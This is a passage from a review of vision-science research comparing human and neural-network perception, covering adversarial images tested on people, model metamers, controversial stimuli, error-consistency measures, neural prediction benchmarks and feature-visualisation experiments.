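Adversarial training doesn't test whether the original network depends on fragile patterns, because it produces a different network, one trained to keep the correct label when an image contains an adversarial perturbation. The new network's accuracy shows how well a network can classify without those patterns, but the original may still depend on them.

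A changed label also doesn't show which cue the network responded to, because the perturbation alters up to 150,528 values at once. The hypothesis that the cue is "texture" or "edges" needs its own test with matched controls.

### Brief exposure

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether perturbations computed on networks also affect people. The usual methods for computing perturbations need access to a system's internal workings, which nobody has for the brain, so they looked for perturbations that worked on ten CNNs at once, hoping these would also affect people. They also blurred each image before it reached the CNNs, to imitate the eye's lower resolution away from the centre of gaze.

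Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks. They chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can notice changes this large, but with unlimited time they generally still recognise the original object.

As the main control, the experimenters turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the aligned ones succeeded on 57% to 89%, depending on the category and condition. People also made more errors with the aligned perturbations. In the cat and dog sessions, for example, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the aligned version than with the flipped one. A general loss of image quality therefore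 cannot fully explain the errors.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, apparently from the same data. They estimate the increase in errors over the flipped control at 4 to 9 percentage points. They also point out that the control has a weakness, because an aligned perturbation may hide the details that separate a cat from a dog, while a flipped one leaves them visible. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made more errors on the adversarial images (13.5% compared with 8.9%), so hidden detail may explain part of the effect.

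Elsayed and colleagues ran a second control that better tests whether the perturbations work only by hiding parts of the image. They showed people a picture of neither a cat nor a dog, such as an airplane, perturbed towards "cat" or "dog", and had them choose between those two answers. Hiding parts of an airplane should not make it look more like a dog than a cat, yet people chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. The effect was statistically significant only among their faster responses.

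Wichmann and Geirhos object to the common reading of this study as proof that adversarial examples exist for people. The images appeared so briefly that people chose correctly between two answers only about 75% of the time, and the paired categories were already similar. The experiment is well suited to detecting a small effect, but it does not test whether a perturbation can change what people see when they can easily recognise the original.

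### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone used images that other researchers had made to mislead networks and had not adjusted for human vision. They told people that a machine had given surprising answers to these pictures and asked them to guess the answers. About 200 people took part in each of seven experiments and 400 in an eighth. In the first experiment, participants chose between the machine's label and a label taken at random from another image in the set.

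Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate the average agreement per person.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
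| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static-like images, eight to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

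The two measures give very different impressions of the tasks with 48 labels. Someone who matched the machine on two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would pass this test by chance. None of the 335 real participants agreed with the machine on even half of the images. Average agreement was still 10%, about five times chance, and nearly everyone could guess some of the labels.

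Two of the experiments served as controls. In one, people chose between the machine's first and second labels, which tested whether they were matching only a crude property such as colour. For a round golden blob, the machine's first choice was "bagel" and its second was "pretzel", which fits the colour just as well. People still tended to prefer the first. In the other, people answered the question "What is this?", so they did not need to think about a machine, and agreement stayed the same.

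Dujmović and colleagues were not satisfied with the first of these controls. The network was over 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice was not necessarily the most tempting alternative for a person. They took ten of the images and chose alternative labels that shared an obvious visual feature with each one. For a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". On average, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and the 25% expected from guessing.

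This shows that the curve picked out one category for the network but not for people. It doesn't show that people and the network responded to different features, because both may have responded to the orange curve. The experimenters also picked the alternatives by eye, which biased the test against agreement. In a later experiment with images that misled at least nine of ten networks, people offered such alternatives agreed with the networks less often than chance, as one would expect if some of the alternatives looked better to people than the network's label.

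Another of their experiments avoids this objection. They generated new static-like images for two networks, then showed people three at a time and asked them to pick the one that best matched a given category. People's agreement with the networks was at chance, and was not significantly higher for any single image. Some fooling images thus contain nothing that people can use, even when they know which category to look for. Zhou and Firestone had found some agreement on static-like images, but those images were made with a different method and often had a small object-like shape near the centre.

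The two teams also disagree about why people can't read some adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the eye may fail to resolve the pattern, in which case the failure reveals little about how people recognise objects. This must be right for some perturbations, since they are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced both readable and unreadable images, and that some changes people see plainly, such as those in colour or pose, still mislead networks.

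Asking people to guess a machine's label tests whether they can predict the network's answer, not whether they would make the same error. Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody thinks it is one. The published 2019 version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* also notes that there may be other reasons to doubt the similarity of people and machines.

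### Small perturbations without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps out of 255. People saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. Both copies showed the same original object, so people could not use it to choose between them. Each of the three main experiments used a different comparison and had nearly 400 participants.

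- One copy made networks more confident in the true category, and the other made them less confident. People favoured the first, but it might simply have been sharper.
- One copy contained a perturbation towards a new category, and the other contained the same perturbation flipped left to right. This matched the strength of the two perturbations. People might still have chosen the more distorted copy, although a separate control indicated that they had not.
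- The copies contained perturbations towards two different categories, such as "cat" and "truck", and the question changed between blocks of trials. A general preference for the sharper or the more distorted copy can't explain why answers to the same pair changed with the question.

In all three experiments, people chose as the networks predicted more often than chance, by 3 to 7 percentage points on average. Even the smallest perturbations, changes of two steps, had a statistically reliable effect. In the third experiment, people followed these perturbations on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to create them followed them on 85.3%.

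An average rate of 52% could mean either that people picked up the pattern on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest, or that they had a slight bias on every trial. The researchers found no sign that a few unusual images produced the whole effect. People also made few errors when naming the object in a single image, even with changes of 16 steps. The perturbations therefore influenced how people compared two nearly identical pictures without changing what they thought the pictures showed.

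In a further experiment, people compared perturbations from a CNN with perturbations from a network that uses attention, as a ViT does. They more often chose the attention network's perturbations as closer to the target category. Those perturbations contained more edges, and Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that reliance on shape brings a network closer to human perception. The support for this is thin, because edge strength correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16) and the networks may differ in many other ways. When the experimenters tested the two kinds of perturbation in separate conditions, neither was reliably more effective.

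### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos doubt that people have adversarial examples in the sense that networks do. For a network *f*, an image *i* and a chosen wrong category *t*, an adversarial example is a perturbation δ for which

f(i + δ) = t and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation and ε is a small limit. Such perturbations exist for practically any image and any target. Wichmann and Geirhos made a ResNet-50 classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile by changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, about 2.5 steps out of 255. They conjecture that no change of this size would make a person see a crocodile.

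They also describe a test that could prove them wrong, in which people would look directly at an image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". Hard images, ambiguous images and visual illusions would not count because they are special cases, whereas adversarial examples for networks can be made from any photograph. They base the conjecture on the idea that people rely heavily on shape, which a tiny change cannot alter very much.

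The evidence so far fits the conjecture but can't establish it. Experimenters find perturbations for a network by computing how its score depends on every pixel. They can't do this for a person, so they rely on imperfect stand-ins and might well miss a suitable perturbation even if one exists. Veerabadran and colleagues mention a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier that makes some errors on noisy images must also have adversarial examples. This would apply to people too, but it would not mean that people and networks have the same ones.

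Firestone raises a different concern, that tests may be too insensitive to reveal what people share with machines. Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied this with sound in *Can you hear me now?* Earlier researchers had distorted spoken commands so that a speech recogniser still recognised them but no listener could write them down. When Lepori and Firestone gave listeners easier tasks, the listeners could tell the distorted speech from the same recording played backwards, complete familiar phrases and answer simple sums.

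The recordings began as ordinary speech and kept some of its features, so it is not surprising that people could recover part of the message. A photograph of a panda altered to get the label "gibbon" never contained a gibbon, but the lesson about methods still applies to images. In a brain-scanning study, *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) showed 14 people images perturbed towards "gibbon" and found no loss of accuracy. But participants only had to judge whether successive images belonged to the same broad class, living or non-living. Half of the images were human or animal faces, which would have stayed in the living class even if the perturbation had made people see them as gibbons.

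Asking people to look for perturbations would not solve the problem, because detecting a change is different from being influenced by it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used such a task to relate perturbation sizes to human perception. In its survey, 330 people judged whether images had perturbations of 1 to 8 steps. Four of every five images were perturbed, so a person who always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time. Detection rates therefore mean little without the false-alarm rate on clean images.

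Firestone's concern and the crocodile conjecture are compatible. A perturbation can influence people enough for a sensitive test to detect the effect, as Veerabadran and colleagues found, without coming close to changing the category people see.

### Perturbations from robustly trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects on people by changing the network that generated the perturbations. They used several versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training of different strengths. People recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose among nine animal categories.

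Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. With the largest perturbations tested from a robustly trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation was designed to target a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The effect hardly changed with viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

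As a control, Gaziv and colleagues moved each image towards a real photograph of the target category by the same amount. This had no effect, so a change of that size towards the target is not enough by itself. The ordinary ResNet-50 had the same design as the robust version, so the difference between them must come from training. Robust training apparently removes much of a network's sensitivity to patterns that people ignore, and leaves it sensitive to patterns that people also use. The match was not complete, since people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a similar robust network did.

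This does not refute the crocodile conjecture, because the perturbations were larger than the conjecture allows. Gaziv and colleagues measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with a maximum of 30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual with these networks, a perturbation of size 30 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 20 out of 255. The conjecture's limit corresponds to a size of at most 3.9 on the same measure, so the maximum in the study was nearly eight times larger.

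It is also unclear whether people were making an error. If a perturbation gives a dog the visible features of a bird, "bird" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this problem. They could check their images against the judgement of people with unlimited time, but they noted that perturbations that work without a time limit would need another standard for the true category. By the definition used here, an image that both people and the network call a bird is not an adversarial example, and it is better evidence that they use the same cue than that they make the same error.

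More recent work uses networks to find images on which people disagree. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated images near the boundary between two categories and used them to influence individual people's choices. The category pairs with the highest success rates were bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle. People took longer to respond to images that divided opinion more. Adjusting a network to fit the group's answers raised its accuracy in predicting them by about 4%, and adjusting it to individuals added about 2%. Wichmann and Geirhos exclude ambiguous images of this kind, but the images allow a more detailed comparison than a single average for all observers.

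*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) extends the comparison between standard and robust networks to models that predict activity in brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. It reports that small perturbations reveal brain-like response patterns in the robust models but not in the standard ones. A pilot experiment indicated that people could not detect perturbations of the size used. The brain recordings came from existing scans of people looking at natural photographs, so it remains to be tested whether the same perturbations would change activity in a real brain.

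## Where people and networks differ in what they ignore and which errors they make

An adversarial perturbation changes a network's answer although people hardly notice it. Conversely, a network can treat two images as the same when people see them as entirely different. Researchers can now build such images, as well as images on which two networks disagree. They also compare which images people and networks get wrong. All of these tests have found large differences between people and networks, but finding the cue behind a difference takes a further experiment.

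### Images that a network treats as the same

Two images are metamers for a system if they differ physically but the system represents them in the same way. Suppose a layer records only the average brightness of the left and right halves of a row of four pixels. The rows (2, 4, 6, 8) and (0, 6, 7, 7) both give averages of 3 and 7, so they are metamers for that layer. No later layer can distinguish them, because the difference has been lost.

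Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for trained networks and asked people to name them. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. All later stages then matched too, so the network gave the image the same label as the photograph, but earlier stages could still respond differently. They kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of two random photographs match each other, and if the network put it in the right category.

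People saw photographs and metamers, each followed by a noise mask, and chose among 16 categories. If people ignore everything the network ignores, they should still recognise a dog in the metamer of a dog photograph. The traditional test for metamers, which requires people to find the two pictures identical, would be too strict here because people can notice many differences that don't change what the object is.

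The first experiment had 22 participants and used five networks trained on ImageNet. Metamers from the early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people could name what they showed. People recognized fewer metamers from later stages, and their performance was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Their answers to these late metamers showed no reliable pattern. Five more networks, trained on larger sets of images, gave the same result.

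Feather and colleagues found the same result in four networks trained without category labels, so labels were not the cause. These networks had learned to give similar representations to altered copies of the same photograph. Some had more recognisable metamers at the middle stages, but recognition again approached chance at the final stage. The same happened with sound, where late-stage metamers of spoken words resembled noise.

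Networks trained on stylised images favour shape more than ordinary networks do on the conflict test, but their metamers were just as hard to recognise, so a preference for texture was not the cause either.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people in both of the network designs tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But people still recognised the late-stage metamers less well than photographs. Across all the image networks in the main experiments, robustness to adversarial perturbations correlated with recognisability at 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 networks that all had such training, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

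Two modified versions of AlexNet provide more direct evidence that robustness alone doesn't determine how recognisable a network's metamers are. One smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, which prevents the false patterns that coarse sampling creates. The other begins with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but the first had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at its middle stages.

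### Metamers tested on other networks

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of image networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network. Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, so this training probably removes some of the peculiarities.

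This finding rules out the explanation that the noise-like images contain one hidden pattern that all classifiers rely on and people cannot see. A metamer containing that pattern should have worked on other networks too. Adversarial perturbations often carry over from one network to another, so the two methods probably expose partly different properties.

A late-stage metamer shows that the network can produce its usual response without an outline that people would recognise. As with an adversarial perturbation, researchers need further tests to find out which part of the noise produces the response and whether the network relies on the same pattern in photographs.

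People might have peculiarities of their own, but this method can't build metamers for a particular person because it needs access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system need not have so many peculiarities, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many peculiarities people have. *MAME*, a more recent method, works around the lack of access by using people's own responses to guide the search for metamers.

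The test also cannot show that a model recognises images the way people do, only that it differs from them. A program that copied its input unchanged would pass perfectly, since its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself, yet it could not recognise anything.

### Images built to divide two models

Accurate networks mostly classify ordinary photographs the same way, so it is hard to tell which is more like a person. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) describe a hypothetical network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Its labels would match people's on nearly every photograph in the collection, but a less accurate network that didn't use these traces might be closer to human vision.

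Their solution was to build images on which two models give different answers. People then judge the images, and they can't agree with both models. For the digits 7 and 3, the program searches for an image *x* that makes the following score as high as possible:

score(x) = min { A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }

Here A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to the presence of a 7, and so on. If A gives 0.90 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.80 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 7, the four values are 0.90, 0.95 (1 − 0.05), 0.80 and 0.90 (1 − 0.10). The score is the lowest of these, 0.80. If both models classified the image as a 7, B(3) would be close to zero and so would the score. The search started from noise, and an image needed a score of at least 0.75 to count.

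Calling an image an adversarial example requires knowing the correct answer, and experimenters usually assume that a small perturbation doesn't change it. Controversial images don't require this assumption, because experimenters can change an image as much as they like and then ask people what it shows.

In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, and could give high ratings to several digits or to none. Golan and colleagues then correlated each person's ratings with the probabilities from nine models. As a benchmark, they measured how well the average of the other people's ratings predicted each person's ratings.

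When the two models in a pair had learned only to sort images into categories, people often saw no digit in the image, so both models were wrong by human standards. Training one model on pictures without digits did not fix this. A generative model predicted people's ratings best. This kind of model learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image.

The second experiment tested seven models and 60 people on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. JEM-20, a hybrid trained both to classify images and to estimate which images are likely, predicted people's responses best, followed by adversarially trained networks. No model in either experiment predicted people's responses as well as other people's responses did.

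Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include a generative process. Their second experiment makes the comparison fairly well controlled, because JEM-20 has the same architecture as one of the plain classifiers it beat. But JEM-20 also refines its representation of each image in 20 steps before classifying it, which may have helped. The ranking also depends on the mix of images. On ordinary digits alone, the plain classifiers predicted people's responses better than the generative models did, and on controversial photographs alone, JEM-20 was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks.

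### Counting shared errors

Metamers and controversial images are built with the help of particular networks. A simpler comparison uses any set of images and asks whether two observers fail on the same ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, called this error consistency and measured it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

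Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two observers are each right on 80% of images and agree on 80% of them, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Out of 100 images, both fail on 10, compared with the 4 expected. As with the Fleiss' kappa that Kim and colleagues used, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

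The 2020 experiment reused the answers that people had given to the images with conflicting shape and texture.

| Pair of observers | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Although CORnet-S has feedback connections and led the Brain-Score benchmark at the time, it made almost the same errors as ResNet-50. Sixteen standard CNNs agreed with people at close to chance level on line drawings. Agreement was higher on silhouettes, especially for the more accurate networks. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very probably use different strategies.

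But the low figures partly reflect a difference in accuracy. If "correct" means naming the shape, ResNet-50 was correct on 16.3% of images in Hermann and colleagues' experiment, while people were correct on 78% of these images in Kim and colleagues' survey. With those accuracies, κ could not exceed about 0.10 even if the network succeeded only where people did. A κ of 0.068 would then be about two thirds of the maximum, though this estimate is rough because the figures come from different experiments. The gap in accuracy is a real difference between people and the network, but it isn't additional evidence that they find different images hard.

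*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) makes a related criticism, attributing the very high agreement between networks in the 2020 study to biases in the readouts that turn activations into answers. It compared networks' decisions with decisions decoded from recordings of monkeys' brains. Networks agreed with each other about as much (0.23) as two monkeys did (0.22), but agreed less with the monkeys (0.13).

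Kappa also doesn't account for which wrong answer an observer gave, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses another problem, that kappa is imprecise on small sets of images. For the two observers in the example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.55 with 160 images and from 0.31 to 0.44 with 1,280.

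### Shared errors without a shared cue

Suppose a person classifies entirely by outline and a network entirely by texture. Half of the test images are clear and half are blurred. Both observers get all of the clear images and 60% of the blurred ones right, with unrelated errors, so each is 80% correct overall. They agree on all of the clear images and on 52% of the blurred ones (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 76% in total, which gives a κ of 0.25. The observers use different cues, but κ is above zero because blur damages both.

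Two people can also use the same strategy and still have a κ of 0. If both classified by outline but each pressed a wrong key on a random 20% of trials, their κ would be 0. *Beyond accuracy* treats a κ of 0 as proof of different strategies, but this follows only if the errors are systematic. Agreement between people is therefore a better standard for a network than the theoretical maximum of 1.

### Recent networks and the effect of blur

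Networks have moved closer to people since 2020. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, in which the best networks agreed with people about half as much as people agreed with each other. On *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images designed for networks trained on web-scale data, κ between networks and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

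For a while, Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify, had the highest score on the 17 sets, with a κ of 0.31. Some researchers took this as a sign that human vision is generative. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They did the same to the images given to an ordinary classifier, an open version of CLIP, without retraining it.

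| Network and image | κ with people |
|---|---|
| CLIP, original image | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 0.31 |
| CLIP, image shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 |
| CLIP, blurred image | 0.37 |

Wolff and colleagues report that the blurred version halves the remaining gap to the level of agreement between people. If that gap is measured from Imagen's score of 0.31, agreement between people would be about 0.43. Blur also raised CLIP's preference for shape, so neither of Imagen's human-like scores has to be explained by its being a generative model.

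In this experiment, people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly for the eye and brain to pass on much fine detail. The blur that gave the best agreement with people was close to the one that best imitates this loss. CLIP therefore probably disagreed with people partly because it had detail that they could not use, a cause that a value of κ alone would not reveal.

Accuracy may again explain some of the gain. Wolff and colleagues point out that a classifier must be roughly as accurate as people to reach the highest κ, and blurring the images changes accuracy as well as removing detail. A useful control would lower CLIP's accuracy by the same amount in another way, for instance by removing coarse structure and keeping fine detail. Wolff and colleagues also searched for the best filter on the same images they used to score it, so the size of the improvement needs to be confirmed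 on new images.

### Low-level cues and shuffled patches

*What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?* (2025), a review in the *Annual Review of Vision Science*, examines experiments that manipulate images and finds that networks often fail after changes that people tolerate, such as a few altered pixels, a new background or different lighting. Networks can also tolerate changes that people do not, such as randomly rearranging an image's patches. The review concludes that networks have learned relatively low-level cues, which work extremely well on internet photographs but poorly on many other images that people classify easily.

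The first half of this evidence fits the experiments on backgrounds and adversarial perturbations. The example of rearranged patches does not fit the suppression results of Burgert and colleagues. In their main comparison, no network handled shuffled images better than people did. The claim fits networks such as the BagNets, which largely ignore the order of patches, but it doesn't describe how networks in general differ from people.

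Some networks do not depend only on low-level cues. Several ViTs did well on the visual anagrams, which test the use of arrangement. These ViTs might still recognise most photographs by low-level cues, because a network can use arrangement when it has to and simpler cues the rest of the time. A suppression test on the same ViTs would be needed to find out.

### Better classifiers and worse models of the brain

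For some years, networks that classified photographs more accurately were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the primate brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* that this trend has reversed.

The usual test uses recordings made in inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, while monkeys look at pictures. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's activations to the neurons' responses to some of the pictures, then use it to predict the responses to others. On Brain-Score, the best predictions improved as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, at which point the predictions explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The predictions got worse among more accurate networks.

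Linsley and colleagues then tested how well hundreds of classifiers from a public library predicted recordings of neurons in monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. About 30% of the networks matched human accuracy on a relabelled version of ImageNet. EVA-02, a 2023 network that surpassed human accuracy, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data tended to predict the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, nothing the team examined, including the network's size and whether it was a CNN or a ViT, explained the differences in how well they predicted the neurons.

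They suggest this is because the most accurate networks have learned visual features that primates do not use. To test this, they collected maps from a game called ClickMe, in which people mark the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object. They compared these with heatmaps that show how strongly each pixel affects a network's decision. Heatmaps from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people's maps best, explaining about half of the variation, and those from more accurate networks matched much less well.

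Maps of this kind are weaker evidence than the neural predictions. A click records where people think the useful information is, but an outline and a texture can be in the same place, so two maps could agree even though the cues differ. The networks' heatmaps also have the problems of all gradient-based attribution maps, and differences between networks' maps might come partly from how well the method works on each design.

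An experiment that changed the training provides better support. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to match people's maps as well as the labels, and these networks predicted the neurons' responses better and reacted to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way. This shows that networks can become more brain-like, but it does not show that different features caused the original decline, because the extra training may have altered other things.

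The reversal also depends on what researchers measure. Linsley and colleagues note that networks' pattern of errors has become more human-like as their accuracy has increased. Feather and colleagues found no significant relation between the recognisability of a network's metamers and its neural scores. "A worse model of primate vision" is therefore a fair description for predictions of inferotemporal neurons and for ClickMe maps, but not for every comparison.

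### Experiments against prediction scores

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues object to ranking models by how well they predict brains and behaviour. They use an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though the two share no mechanism. Comparing the times would never reveal this difference, but cutting the electricity would, because only the digital clock would stop.

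Experiments that compare networks with people can be prediction-based or controlled. A prediction-based experiment uses many varied images and scores how well the network's responses match people's overall. The cues in such a collection usually vary together, so a network that used only colour could predict human responses that depend on shape. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by varying the cues independently.

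Brain-Score can lose this information even when the original researchers collected it. One of its source studies varied the size, position and orientation of objects, and another compared photographs with line drawings and other altered images, but the benchmark averages over the conditions in both. A network that scored 0.5 on photographs and 0.1 on drawings would get the same average as one that scored 0.3 on both, though the two results have different implications for the role of shape.

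Some of the effects that Jacob and colleagues examined appeared in all five of their trained networks, but most did not. The claim by Bowers and colleagues that networks account for almost no findings from psychology is therefore too strong, though it has some basis. Their methodological point doesn't depend on this claim. Even a network that reproduced every known effect could do so by a different mechanism from the one people use, but each controlled test would leave fewer mechanisms that fit the results.

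Kriegeskorte, who had worked on controversial stimuli, co-wrote a reply, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (2023). It argues that a good model should explain both natural conditions and designed experiments. Networks have an advantage over most psychological theories here because they perform visual tasks and give a testable prediction for any image. When one network fails, researchers can build another, so on this view a failure helps the research programme and does not count against it.

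Both sides agree that controlled experiments matter, but they disagree about what a failed test refutes. The reply is right that ResNet-50's failure is weak evidence about networks in general. But it treats networks as a language for expressing hypotheses, and no experiment can refute a language. A claim that networks explain human vision becomes testable only when its supporters name the network, its training and the results that would count against it. Controversial stimuli help because they are images for which two named models make different predictions. They still don't isolate a cue, because the model that better predicts people's responses may have responded to any of the image's many properties.

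Wichmann and Geirhos call networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects. They treat prediction and explanation as separate virtues, and accept that a model may have one without the other. A network that predicts which photographs people will misname could help someone design road signs, even if it relies on a different cue from the one people use. For a vision scientist who wants to know why people misname them, it would be only a starting point.

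## Feature visualisations tested by asking people to predict a unit's response

If a feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied it should be able to predict which new images will activate the unit. Four studies published between 2020 and 2023 tested this. Visualisations usually helped people somewhat, but photographs that strongly activate the unit helped as much or more whenever researchers tested both. A 2026 control experiment showed that people can get part of their score in the most common version of the test without knowing what the unit responds to.

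### Making a feature visualisation

Researchers call the method activation maximisation. A program starts with an image of random noise and calculates the gradient of the unit's activation, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the activation would change if that value rose slightly. It then moves all the pixel values a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

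new image = old image + step size × gradient

For example, an invented unit might receive two pixel values between 0 and 1 and have the activation x₁ − 0.5x₂. Its gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −0.5 for the second. If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 0.25. A step of size 0.1 changes them to 0.6 and 0.45, which raises the activation to 0.375. The program continues until the first pixel is white (1) and the second is black (0), where the activation is 1. In a real network the gradient depends on the image, so the program recalculates it at every step. For a whole channel of a CNN, the program usually maximises the average activation over all positions.

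Adversarial perturbations come from the same kind of calculation, and an unconstrained visualisation often looks like one: fine noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to people. Researchers therefore add constraints. One option is to subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural, so that the program maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the activation for image x, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, for instance by the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Other programs blur the image after each step, which also removes genuine edges, or repeatedly shift, rotate and rescale it so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. The standard method, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017, combines such random changes with a preference for broad patterns over fine ones. An image generator can produce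 more realistic pictures, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it is then impossible to separate the network's contribution from the generator's.

Simpler constraints also change the image. If the program for the two-pixel unit subtracts (x₁ − x₂)² as a penalty, the best image has pixel values of 1 and 0.75. The second pixel is now fairly bright, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that brightness there raises the activation, when it actually lowers it. Real visualisations also give up some activation to make the image easier to read. When Fel and colleagues removed the random cropping, the added noise and a transparency mask from their method, the score for the target category rose from 5.12 to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs of that category.

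### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of this kind on units in a network's intermediate layers. Earlier studies had asked people to predict only a network's final answers. Borowski and colleagues used GoogLeNet, the network for which Olah and colleagues had developed their method.

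On each trial of the main task, a person saw nine reference images on one side of the screen that activated a unit strongly, and nine on the other side that activated it weakly. The references were either synthetic images or ImageNet photographs. Between the two groups were two new photographs, the queries, one from the top of the unit's range of activations and one from the bottom. The person chose the query they thought activated the unit strongly, and then learned whether they were right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

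Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also tested simpler displays.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
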